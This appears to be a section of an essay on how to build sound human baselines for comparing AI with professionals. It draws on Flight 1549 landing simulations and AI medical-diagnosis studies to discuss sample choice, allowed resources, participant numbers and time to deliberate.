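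*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) describes a better test of AI alone, built from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain. It scores the AI on the cost of the tests it orders and on whether it misses a diagnosis that needs urgent treatment. Emergency doctors' scores on those measures would be a more relevant baseline than their ability to guess the final diagnosis from notes.

### What makes a human baseline sound

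Anyone who compares AI with people has to decide whom to test, how many, under what conditions, and how to make sure they try. For Flight 1549, for example, the time allowed changed the verdict. Many researchers leave out such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises AI researchers for often using people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, as their human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample makes sense for testing general abilities, but not for judging a system that lands airliners. For a professional task, the sample should come from the people who would otherwise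 do the job.

The resources people are allowed to use can matter as much as who they are. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. The system got about 83% right, and doctors who could look things up got about 36%, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the version of the study Microsoft released in 2025, doctors who could not look anything up scored about 20%. Other changes between the versions may explain part of the rise, but banning reference books is an odd way to test how doctors work. The doctors were also generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), who would normally refer cases like these to a specialist.

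*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report such conditions, along with any differences between the human test and the AI's. Applied to the two main examples, these requirements reveal different weaknesses:

| | Flight 1549 simulations | Boston diagnosis study |
|---|---|---|
| People | Pilots who knew the scenario | Doctors from another specialty |
| Number | 15 usable runs, one run with a delay | 2 doctors, 79 patients |
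| Conditions | Realistic aircraft, no surprise | Real cases, no patient to examine |
| Effort | High, but no lives at risk | 237 lists from each doctor |
| Probable effect on the baseline | Too strict for a real crew | Unclear |

The small number of doctors is a bigger problem than the small number of patients. At the second stage, o1 was right about seven more patients than the better doctor, but the better doctor was right about eight more than the other doctor. Two people who differ this much cannot show how well most doctors would do. The NTSB's figures have a similar weakness because they count runs rather than pilots, so one very good pilot could account for several of the successful landings.

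### What changes when people have time

Pilots and doctors need licences, and airlines test their pilots regularly, so standards of competence are much clearer in these professions than in road traffic. This rules out the weakest baselines, such as judging an autopilot by the average member of the public, but evaluators still have to choose between a trainee, a typical professional and the best in the field.

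When people have time to think, others can also judge their reasons. Sullenberger compared LaGuardia, Teterboro and the river, and asked his first officer for ideas. Investigators could later examine whether his reasons were good. They could hardly do that for a driver who looked up and braked 0.4 seconds later. So the argument that people only react in emergencies is a much weaker reason to reject considered judgement as a baseline in cases like his.

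Sullenberger said that the crew had no time to discuss every decision and had to work almost intuitively. His explanations come from interviews after the event, and anyone's choices can seem more orderly in hindsight than they were, but the cockpit recording confirms when he ruled out each airport.

Training also makes shock a weaker excuse. Passengers can reasonably expect a pilot to handle an engine failure on take-off, because pilots practise it. But Flight 1549's crew had never practised losing both engines at low altitude, and neither had crews at the other A320 operators the NTSB contacted. The pilots could hardly be blamed for not having trained for it.
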